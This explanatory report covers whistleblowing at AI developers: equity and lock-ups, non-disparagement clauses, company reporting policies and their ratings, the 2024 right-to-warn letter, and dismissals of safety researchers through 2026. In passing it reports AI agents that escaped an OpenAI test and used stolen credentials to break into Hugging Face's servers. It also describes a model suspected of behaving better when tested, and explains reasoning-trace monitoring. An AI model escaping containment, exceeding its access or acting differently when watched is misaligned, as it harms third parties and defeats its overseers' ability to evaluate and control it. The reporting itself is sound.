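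Listed companies often restrict trading by staff further, for example by barring sales before each set of results. Before its listing, Anthropic considered requiring ordinary employees to sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. In these plans, an employee sets the timing or price of future sales while they have no inside information, and a broker makes the sales. Nadia's sales could go ahead after she learned of the bad result, but only if she had set up the plan beforehand.

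A listing also makes it easier for employees to see how much money dissent could cost them. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, so employees' holdings lost about a fifth of their value in two days. But if shares fall that far after a colleague's warning, there will be many other possible explanations, which may make it harder to blame the colleague.

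Employees' shares give them little formal power over the company's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Staff other than the co-founders also receive a special class of stock, but it carries votes only on limited matters and has no economic value.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and its staggered lock-up on share sales runs until mid-2027. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing the same month, but CTech, an Israeli technology news site, later reported that it was considering a delay. Until OpenAI lists, most of its employees will need the company's cooperation to sell their shares.

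## What do AI developers' contracts and speaking-up policies say today?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped routinely using non-disparagement clauses in 2024. Both now publish rules on how staff can report safety concerns, while Google DeepMind and xAI publish much less. Meta is still enforcing a non-disparagement clause against a former executive.

A reporting policy usually gives an employee weaker rights than a contract gives the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so. A company can sue an employee over an NDA, but the employee may be unable to enforce the company's promise not to retaliate unless a statute also forbids retaliation.

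### OpenAI

OpenAI still has the exception it made in 2024 for mutual non-disparagement agreements, according to its survey answers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI also told the institute that its confidentiality clauses can limit some public disclosures but don't restrict reports made internally or to regulators. OpenAI (2026) said in a January statement that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

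OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy, three pages long, in October 2024. The 13-page version that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The examples include gaps in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. The policy would probably cover Lena, the tester who suspects that a model behaves better when it is being tested.

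If her colleagues dismiss her concern, Lena can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who she is. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify her. But if only three people ran the test she describes, her manager could probably guess that she made the report.

Compliance then works with experts to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. In an earlier round of the survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said that staff could also report to a board member or committee. The published policy doesn't mention this option, so an employee who relies on the policy can't be sure that the board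 will see a safety concern.

OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. AIWI counts these deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but they appear only in the part on misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to say when the review has ended but sets no deadline.

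OpenAI employees may report to an outside authority, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling the company first. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and only its appendix for the European Union mentions that the law may protect public disclosure, for example when the danger is imminent. Yet when the Future of Life Institute asked about external disclosure, with accredited journalists among its examples, OpenAI replied that it fully protects such disclosure, but attached a note that mentioned only government agencies. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media.

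AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy and found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI still objects that employees cannot appeal and that the policy has no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. It also points out that the policy doesn't promise the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires.

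### Anthropic's concealed agreements

Anthropic's non-disparagement terms became public soon after OpenAI's. In mid-2024 a LessWrong user, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. The user knew of no threat to anyone's vested equity, but said Anthropic had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to sign.

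Current Anthropic employees and one person who had left in June 2023 replied that they had signed no such terms. Their denials proved little, because companies usually present these terms only when people leave. Someone who still worked there, or who had resigned without a severance offer, might never have seen the clause.

Replying for Anthropic in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also said that Anthropic had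 never tied such an agreement to vested equity.

McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. One reader objected that this implied no agreement had plainly required secrecy, and asked him to confirm on the record that some had. McCandlish replied only that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. That is close to an admission, but nobody has published one of the agreements to settle the question.

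Another commenter, who had run a startup, defended the company. This person had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. An employee who refused to sign would typically lose a few weeks' or months' salary that they had not yet earned. That is far less pressure than OpenAI put on Omar, who stood to lose stock he had spent two years earning. But the effect on public debate could be similar, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or had been paid to keep quiet.

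McCandlish's promise not to enforce old agreements also has limits. It covers safety concerns, so a former employee who wants to criticise Anthropic's treatment of its staff has less assurance. He made the promise in a forum comment, which may be no more binding than OpenAI's release emails. He added that Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations under mutual agreements. This protects the former employee from criticism by the company, and is not a statement that Anthropic will enforce the employee's obligations.

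In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether any company agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. Anthropic answered no. Its answer about confidentiality is hard to take literally, since any ordinary duty to keep test results secret could deter someone from disclosing a risk.

### How Anthropic handles safety reports

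Anthropic's published reporting policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under unpublished internal policies.

Anthropic staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Complaints about that officer go to Anthropic's president. Both are executives. The Future of Life Institute read a March 2026 version of the policy and gave Anthropic no points for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, such as a line to a board committee.

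A February 2026 update let employees make informal inquiries about a possible breach, which could help those who are unsure whether what they have seen breaks the rules. Anthropic scores full marks for telling staff they can go to outside authorities and for protecting reports to regulators, but zero for protecting disclosure to the media.

The scope of the whistleblowing policy also depends on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. Version 3.0 weakened earlier commitments to pause development, and the institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change. If the company drops a commitment, an employee can no longer report a breach of it. Anthropic told the institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing rules also cover credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been violated, but that assurance does not appear to come from the published document.

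### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's public code of conduct lists several reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Most of what outsiders know beyond that comes from the company's survey answers. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that clauses in its agreements limit only public disclosure, but it did not specify whether it meant non-disparagement clauses, confidentiality clauses or both. It reported no changes in 2026.

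Google DeepMind also said it allows anonymous reports and broadly protects external disclosure when internal channels fail. The institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media, the best score of any company. Staff would need to see the internal policy before relying on this protection. However, AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that ranked Google in the bottom three.

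Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now **Meta**), signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later published a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she could owe $50,000 for each breach. Her case isn't about AI, but it gives any AI researcher who has signed a similar clause with Meta reason to take that clause seriously.

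Meta makes its whistleblower policy available to staff and summarizes it publicly in its code of conduct. The company told the institute that it was also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously. The reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a complaint about a model may reach the executive in charge of building it.

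xAI has published no policy and left the 2025 question about non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses blank. Its other answers describe a policy that covers only violations of law, which would exclude Lena's concern. It accepts anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the sender's identity, and it protects outside disclosure only to a competent regulator.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't include Microsoft in its ratings, but mentions it as one of the large companies that are highly transparent about their whistleblowing systems, including by publishing annual statistics. Such statistics can show whether employees use a channel, but not what Microsoft's separation agreements forbid.

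### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. OpenAI was then the only frontier AI developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI.

The campaign sorts companies into levels. At Level 0, a company discloses only that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report, what they can report and how investigations work. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers were. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, because the policies contain no trade secrets. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies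 in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral still hadn't published full policies by the July 2026 index. AIWI credits Anthropic with acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. But SB 53, which requires large developers to provide an internal reporting channel, took effect two weeks after Anthropic published, so it's hard to say how much the campaign contributed.

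### The ratings

The institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protections, investigations, governance of the system and provisions specific to AI. It draws most of the items from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A company gets zero on any item the institute has no information about.

| Company | Non-disparagement terms | Evidence for those terms | Published reporting policy | Score, July 2026 |
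|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Says it has removed them | Co-founder's statement, survey | Breaches of its safety policy only | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear; some clauses limit public disclosure | Survey | Google's code of conduct only | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Mutual agreements only | Leaked contracts (2024), survey | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | Enforcing at least one | Arbitration ruling | Summary only | 4.7 |
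| xAI | Unknown | Survey question left blank | No | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Unknown | None | Not assessed; publishes statistics | Not rated |

The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's score to 5.6. Google received 10 on all four AI-specific items but only 9 for the group. A 10 for the group would raise its score to 5.8 and put it first.

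Companies also get higher scores for answering questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Meta's score then more than doubled. But Meta was not among the companies in the 2025 survey and answered in 2026, so much of the rise may reflect better information about existing rules.

A panel of seven experts separately grades each company's governance, taking into account its legal structure and its record with people who speak up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The Future of Life Institute particularly criticized Meta, calling its policy scores reasonable but saying that the company's enforcement against critics undermined them.

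Every rated company scored zero on whether it checks on whistleblowers for at least 12 months after an investigation. Under its policy, OpenAI may contact some whistleblowers 30 to 45 days after a case closes. A company that wanted to punish Lena could wait until her next performance review.

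## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter ask for, and how much has been granted?

Eighteen days after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies for four promises that would let staff warn outsiders about dangerous technology without risking their jobs or savings.

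### The people behind it

Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, according to an Associated Press report cited in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had approached Kokotajlo after reading the Vox story, represented the group without charge.

By TIME's count, eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Of the five signatories still at either company, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, had no complaint about either employer and wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The four anonymous current employees probably feared reprisals, but they were a tiny share of OpenAI's staff, so their anonymity doesn't show how common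 that fear was.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton and Bengio pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, and Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Hinton had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how good their safeguards are, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, gave the example of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks. If the team responsible for it gets too little time to do the work properly, outsiders can't tell,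 and the team can complain only to OpenAI.

### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism about risk, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering is broader than cancelling, and would plausibly include shutting a critic out of a tender offer. In the invented case of Nadia, the engineer deciding whether to publish a warning, a promise not to exclude her from tender offers would cut the expected cost of speaking out from $955,000 to $670,000. Most of that $670,000 is unvested stock, which the principle doesn't protect. The principle also lets companies ban criticism unrelated to risk, such as complaints about pay.

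The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. The signatories didn't define "verifiably", but presumably they wanted staff to be able to check that nobody could trace a report, instead of relying on the company's word.

The third principle, open criticism, would let employees raise concerns under their own names with the same three recipients or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. This goes further than dropping non-disparagement clauses, because some confidential facts are not trade secrets. For example, an employee could probably reveal that the company had skipped two weeks of promised safety tests, which many NDAs would forbid.

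The fourth principle protects people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily. They also made the order of steps depend on whether the company had set up the anonymous channel:

- If an adequate channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation exists, employees should use it first.
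- If it doesn't exist, employees keep the freedom to go straight to the public.

A company that built a good channel would therefore face fewer public disclosures. Ziegler and another signatory, William Saunders, said the aim was to get companies to create a channel that staff would use.

Suppose Lena, the tester who suspects that a model behaves better when it is being tested, sends an anonymous report a month before launch. If nobody responds, she could reasonably conclude the channel has failed. But the independent experts might instead study her evidence and decide she is wrong. The letter does not specify whether she could then publish, or how long she would have to wait for their answer.

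### How the companies replied

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In a fuller statement reported in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), it cited an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders. OpenAI also said it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements, although it had kept the mutual ones. It warned that disclosures could help "bad actors" misuse its technology.

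OpenAI did not commit to the four principles. AIWI notes that OpenAI's hotline had been running since April, so it was not a concession to the signatories. The hotline also offered no route to a regulator or an independent organisation. A Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times.

### Leaks, lone judgement and trust

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, criticised the letter in posts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in *OpenAI #8*. He agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but he thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit, and that such disclosures could be dangerous even if well meant.

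The letter's safeguard for trade secrets only partly answers Achiam. It is part of the principle on open criticism, and the separate principle on going public expressly covers confidential information. Staff who went public would still have to avoid unnecessary disclosure. For example, a tester who found that a model could help make a biological weapon could warn the public without publishing the model's instructions. "Carte blanche" is therefore an exaggeration. But Achiam had reason to worry that the letter would have let staff go public immediately, because no company was known to have a channel to all three recipients in June 2024.

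He suggested that companies should instead let staff discuss risks without using confidential material. This would be much safer for the companies, but it would do little for an employee who knows that their company has broken a safety commitment, since the proof is usually confidential. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's exit contract and later worked at METR, listed confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to criticism of AI companies. In her view, they rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside a company.

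Achiam also objected to staff acting on their own judgement. The anonymous channel would reduce this problem because other people would see the evidence first, but the employee would still decide alone whether the channel had failed. The letter also doesn't require the concern to be reasonable, though the signatories could have borrowed the "reasonable belief" test from whistleblower law.

Mowshowitz supported the other three principles but thought the one on going public went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He preferred that employees break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences, although he thought companies should not sue or blacklist them. His approach would discourage careless leaks, but also well-founded warnings from people who can't afford to lose their jobs. And while a willingness to make sacrifices shows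 that someone is sincere, they could still be wrong.

Achiam's last objection was about trust between colleagues. He said that AI companies had let their staff talk freely in public about catastrophic risk as long as they kept confidential information private. If safety researchers claimed a right to publish that information, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She wrote that colleagues had asked for her opinion on ethical concerns before launches, even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

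Askell's experience shows that people may welcome a colleague who objects to them directly, but it is weaker evidence about a colleague who might later go to the press. The trade-secret safeguard doesn't do much to preserve trust, because a product team may fear the release of an embarrassing test result as much as the loss of a training method. A working anonymous channel would probably do more, since it would make publication a last resort.

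### The scorecard in December 2026

| What the letter asked for | Have companies adopted it? | Have laws in force adopted it? |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risk, and no interference with vested pay | In part. Anthropic says it has dropped such bans; OpenAI keeps mutual ones | In part. California protects certain reports of catastrophic risk from contractual bans, but not public criticism |
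| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts | In part. Several companies take anonymous reports, but none has published a route to all three recipients | In part. California requires large developers to have an internal channel, and New York's attorney general accepts anonymous complaints |
| Open criticism, including in public | In part. Practice varies, and OpenAI treats media leaks as misconduct | In part. American AI law protects some reports to officials and managers, but not to the public |
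| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Not at all in any published policy | In part. European Union law protects some public disclosures; American AI law does not |

Companies have made the most progress on ending agreements that ban criticism, but OpenAI and Anthropic say they had begun dropping theirs before the letter. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 in January 2026 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta and xAI received zero.

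The letter may have had more influence on legislators. AIWI credits the wider case, including the revelations about OpenAI's contracts, with influencing California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. SB 53 builds on a report by Bommasani and colleagues that refers to the signatories' demands. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom SB 53 protects and weakened its safeguards. The federal bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the strongest proposal, has not become law.

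Staff still have no company-run anonymous route to independent experts. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026). That commitment covers the companies' own dealings with evaluators, not staff access to them, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". Days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate an incident. OpenAI said the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns.

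Some employees do criticise the industry openly. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. But a general warning like this needs no confidential evidence, so it shows less about what a company will tolerate than a report of a failed safety test would.

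Judging by its survey answers, Google DeepMind comes closest to accepting disclosure as a last resort, but its policy is not public. No developer has published a channel that meets the letter's standard, so the signatories' rule would still allow staff to take their concerns straight to the public. No developer has accepted that rule, and an employee who relied on it could lose their job or face a lawsuit.

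## What has happened to AI insiders who raised concerns?

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, the same month Kokotajlo resigned and refused to sign its exit agreement. By October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed at least four more people who had raised concerns, and others had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not dismiss any of the five for raising concerns.

### Four people who left OpenAI in 2024

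Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment, OpenAI's research team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its model weights or its most important training methods. He said he first shared it with colleagues and some company leaders. A few weeks later, a major security incident prompted him to send it to some board members, and he said HR then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

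OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He told Patel that he had removed sensitive material first and that colleagues often sought outside feedback this way. He said that when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

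He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than giving him another warning. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. These accounts contradict each other, and outsiders have little evidence beyond the two statements. After his dismissal, he published a widely read series of essays about AI and started an investment fund.

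Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and both left the company in mid-May 2024. A couple of days after resigning, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

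Altman did not contest the criticism and replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the team and set up the Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* describes the committee as an attempt to address such concerns on the company's own terms, since many of its members already sat on the board. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work. In Hirschman's terms, he used voice as well as exit, because he disclosed the shortage of computing power, which outsiders could not have known about. His skills made it easy for him to find another job, which is not true of everyone who might have a concern.

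William Saunders, who signed the right-to-warn letter, had left the same team in February 2024. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's security had been weak for long periods while he worked there. He said that he or hundreds of other engineers could have got around the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His testimony partly supports Aschenbrenner's memo, but the two had been colleagues, and only OpenAI could show whether it had since fixed the weaknesses Saunders described.

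Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. In October, he told the New York Times that the company had broken the law by training ChatGPT on copyrighted material. He argued in an essay that this was not "fair use", the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI maintained that it was. Outsiders could largely check Balaji's case, unlike Saunders's, because it depended on the law and on ChatGPT's effects on other websites. Balaji died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

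### An executive and an engineer

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, according to the Wall Street Journal. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. She told colleagues that it could harm users and doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. She also thought the company's safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak.

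OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Her case is harder for outsiders to judge than Aschenbrenner's, because the alleged misconduct is unrelated to the concern she raised. It would help to know when the colleague complained, whether the managers who handled the complaint were the ones pushing for adult mode, and what OpenAI had done in similar cases. A complaint made before she objected to the product would favour the company. But even a well-founded complaint wouldn't rule out retaliation if OpenAI usually gave warnings for similar conduct.

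A lawsuit can bring out such evidence, because a plaintiff whose case gets far enough can demand internal documents and question managers under oath. A former xAI engineer filed a lawsuit in June 2026. The complaint that opens a lawsuit gives only the plaintiff's side, and many employment cases settle before a court decides who is right.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026, after four months as a researcher there and two months before any of his stock would have vested. He has since testified in New York.

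The pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite give a rough idea of what Coxon gave up. An Anthropic engineer on median pay would earn about $245,000 to $317,000 in equity a year. If six months' worth vests at once, someone who leaves just before the vesting date gives up between $120,000 and $160,000, at the value used in those figures. Coxon would have reached that date around November, the month Anthropic listed its shares.

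Anyone who left Anthropic after four months, for any reason, would have lost the same amount of stock as Coxon, so the loss was not a punishment. It is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right about the risk. Leaving without stock also made him unusually free to testify, because Anthropic could no longer fire him and he wouldn't lose money if his testimony lowered the share price.

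In his four months at the company, he may have had enough time to find out what colleagues believed about the dangers, but he had little time to observe how executives decide whether to release a model.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On or around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, which became public in July, agents that escaped from OpenAI's test used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. METR published a detailed report in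 late August, according to ABC News.

Balesni was working on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they act. A person or another model can check this text for warning signs, such as a plan to leave the test environment. The method works only if the text is legible and reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

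On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique used in Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI reportedly suspected that someone had leaked details and began looking for the source.

According to Free Press Journal's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An employee can refuse such a request, but an at-will employee may be fired for refusing.

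The team found that some of the three had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It suspected them of passing him details of OpenAI's model designs. The chats reportedly used a setting that deletes messages after a set time. That setting would help someone hide a leak, but people who care about security also turn it on by habit. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether the researchers revealed secrets.

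OpenAI had another reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

### The reasons each researcher was given

The three describe different explanations:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
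- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, as Koch and his co-authors recount.
- **Wang** says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. The department did not do so. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

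On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. The researchers also posted the letter on X.

They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they did not believe their outside contacts had gone beyond their jobs. They said that the incident had no precedent and that OpenAI's internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. Korbak had believed that the company's rules and norms allowed close communication with evaluators. Balesni had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and coordinated with board members and executives, who supported his work on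 monitorability.

In the passages that news outlets quoted, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting safety staff talk openly with outside experts. They did not ask for their jobs back in those passages. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

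### OpenAI's "breach of trust" explanation

OpenAI replied on X the next day. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns, and praised their willingness to challenge ideas.

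A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the investigation had revealed a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations, and the company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

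OpenAI and the researchers both publicly support monitorable models and outside audits. This is consistent with the company's claim that it did not dismiss the researchers for their views. But executives can endorse a policy and still resent employees who press them to carry it out.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. According to published accounts, its inquiry began with a suspected leak about Astra's design, not a safety complaint. Companies often refuse to discuss the details of a dismissal, to protect privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, so OpenAI's vagueness is not an admission. The three explanations also do not contradict each other, since a "pattern of misconduct" could include all of them.

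The researchers' case is strongest on METR. If OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation, Korbak could have broken one without realising it, and it would be hard to argue that he violated "clear policies". This defence is weaker for the messages to Greenblatt, because published accounts don't describe Greenblatt as part of the METR audit, and most technology companies have long-standing rules against giving outsiders details of an unreleased design.

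The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Korbak's work with METR, which could hardly have audited the incident without seeing non-public information. He presumably means that he shared nothing without permission. If so, the disagreement is largely about who had authorised what. Documents could help to settle it, including Korbak's instructions for dealing with METR, Balesni's messages to his managers, and the dated record that Wang's request to the IT department should have left.

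Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have examined that evidence. In September, the same month OpenAI questioned them about the leak, all three researchers also posted on X to highlight safety problems or call for AI companies to slow development. The timing therefore fits either explanation.

Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly sharing it. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. A company can, without contradiction, admit evaluators and still insist on approving what its staff tell them. But an evaluator who learns only what the company has approved is less independent than Altman's phrase implies.

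OpenAI's reporting policy lets staff take concerns to outside authorities. Employees can't rely on that permission to go to METR or Redwood Research, which have the expertise to assess a problem with a model but are private organisations. A court might also treat what Korbak told METR as duty speech, like Lena's memo, because talking to METR was his job.

### Congress takes up the case

The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI. The main official step was a letter to Altman on 29 October from 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

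Constantin reports that the lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. The lawmakers are members of the minority party, so their letter can't compel OpenAI to answer.

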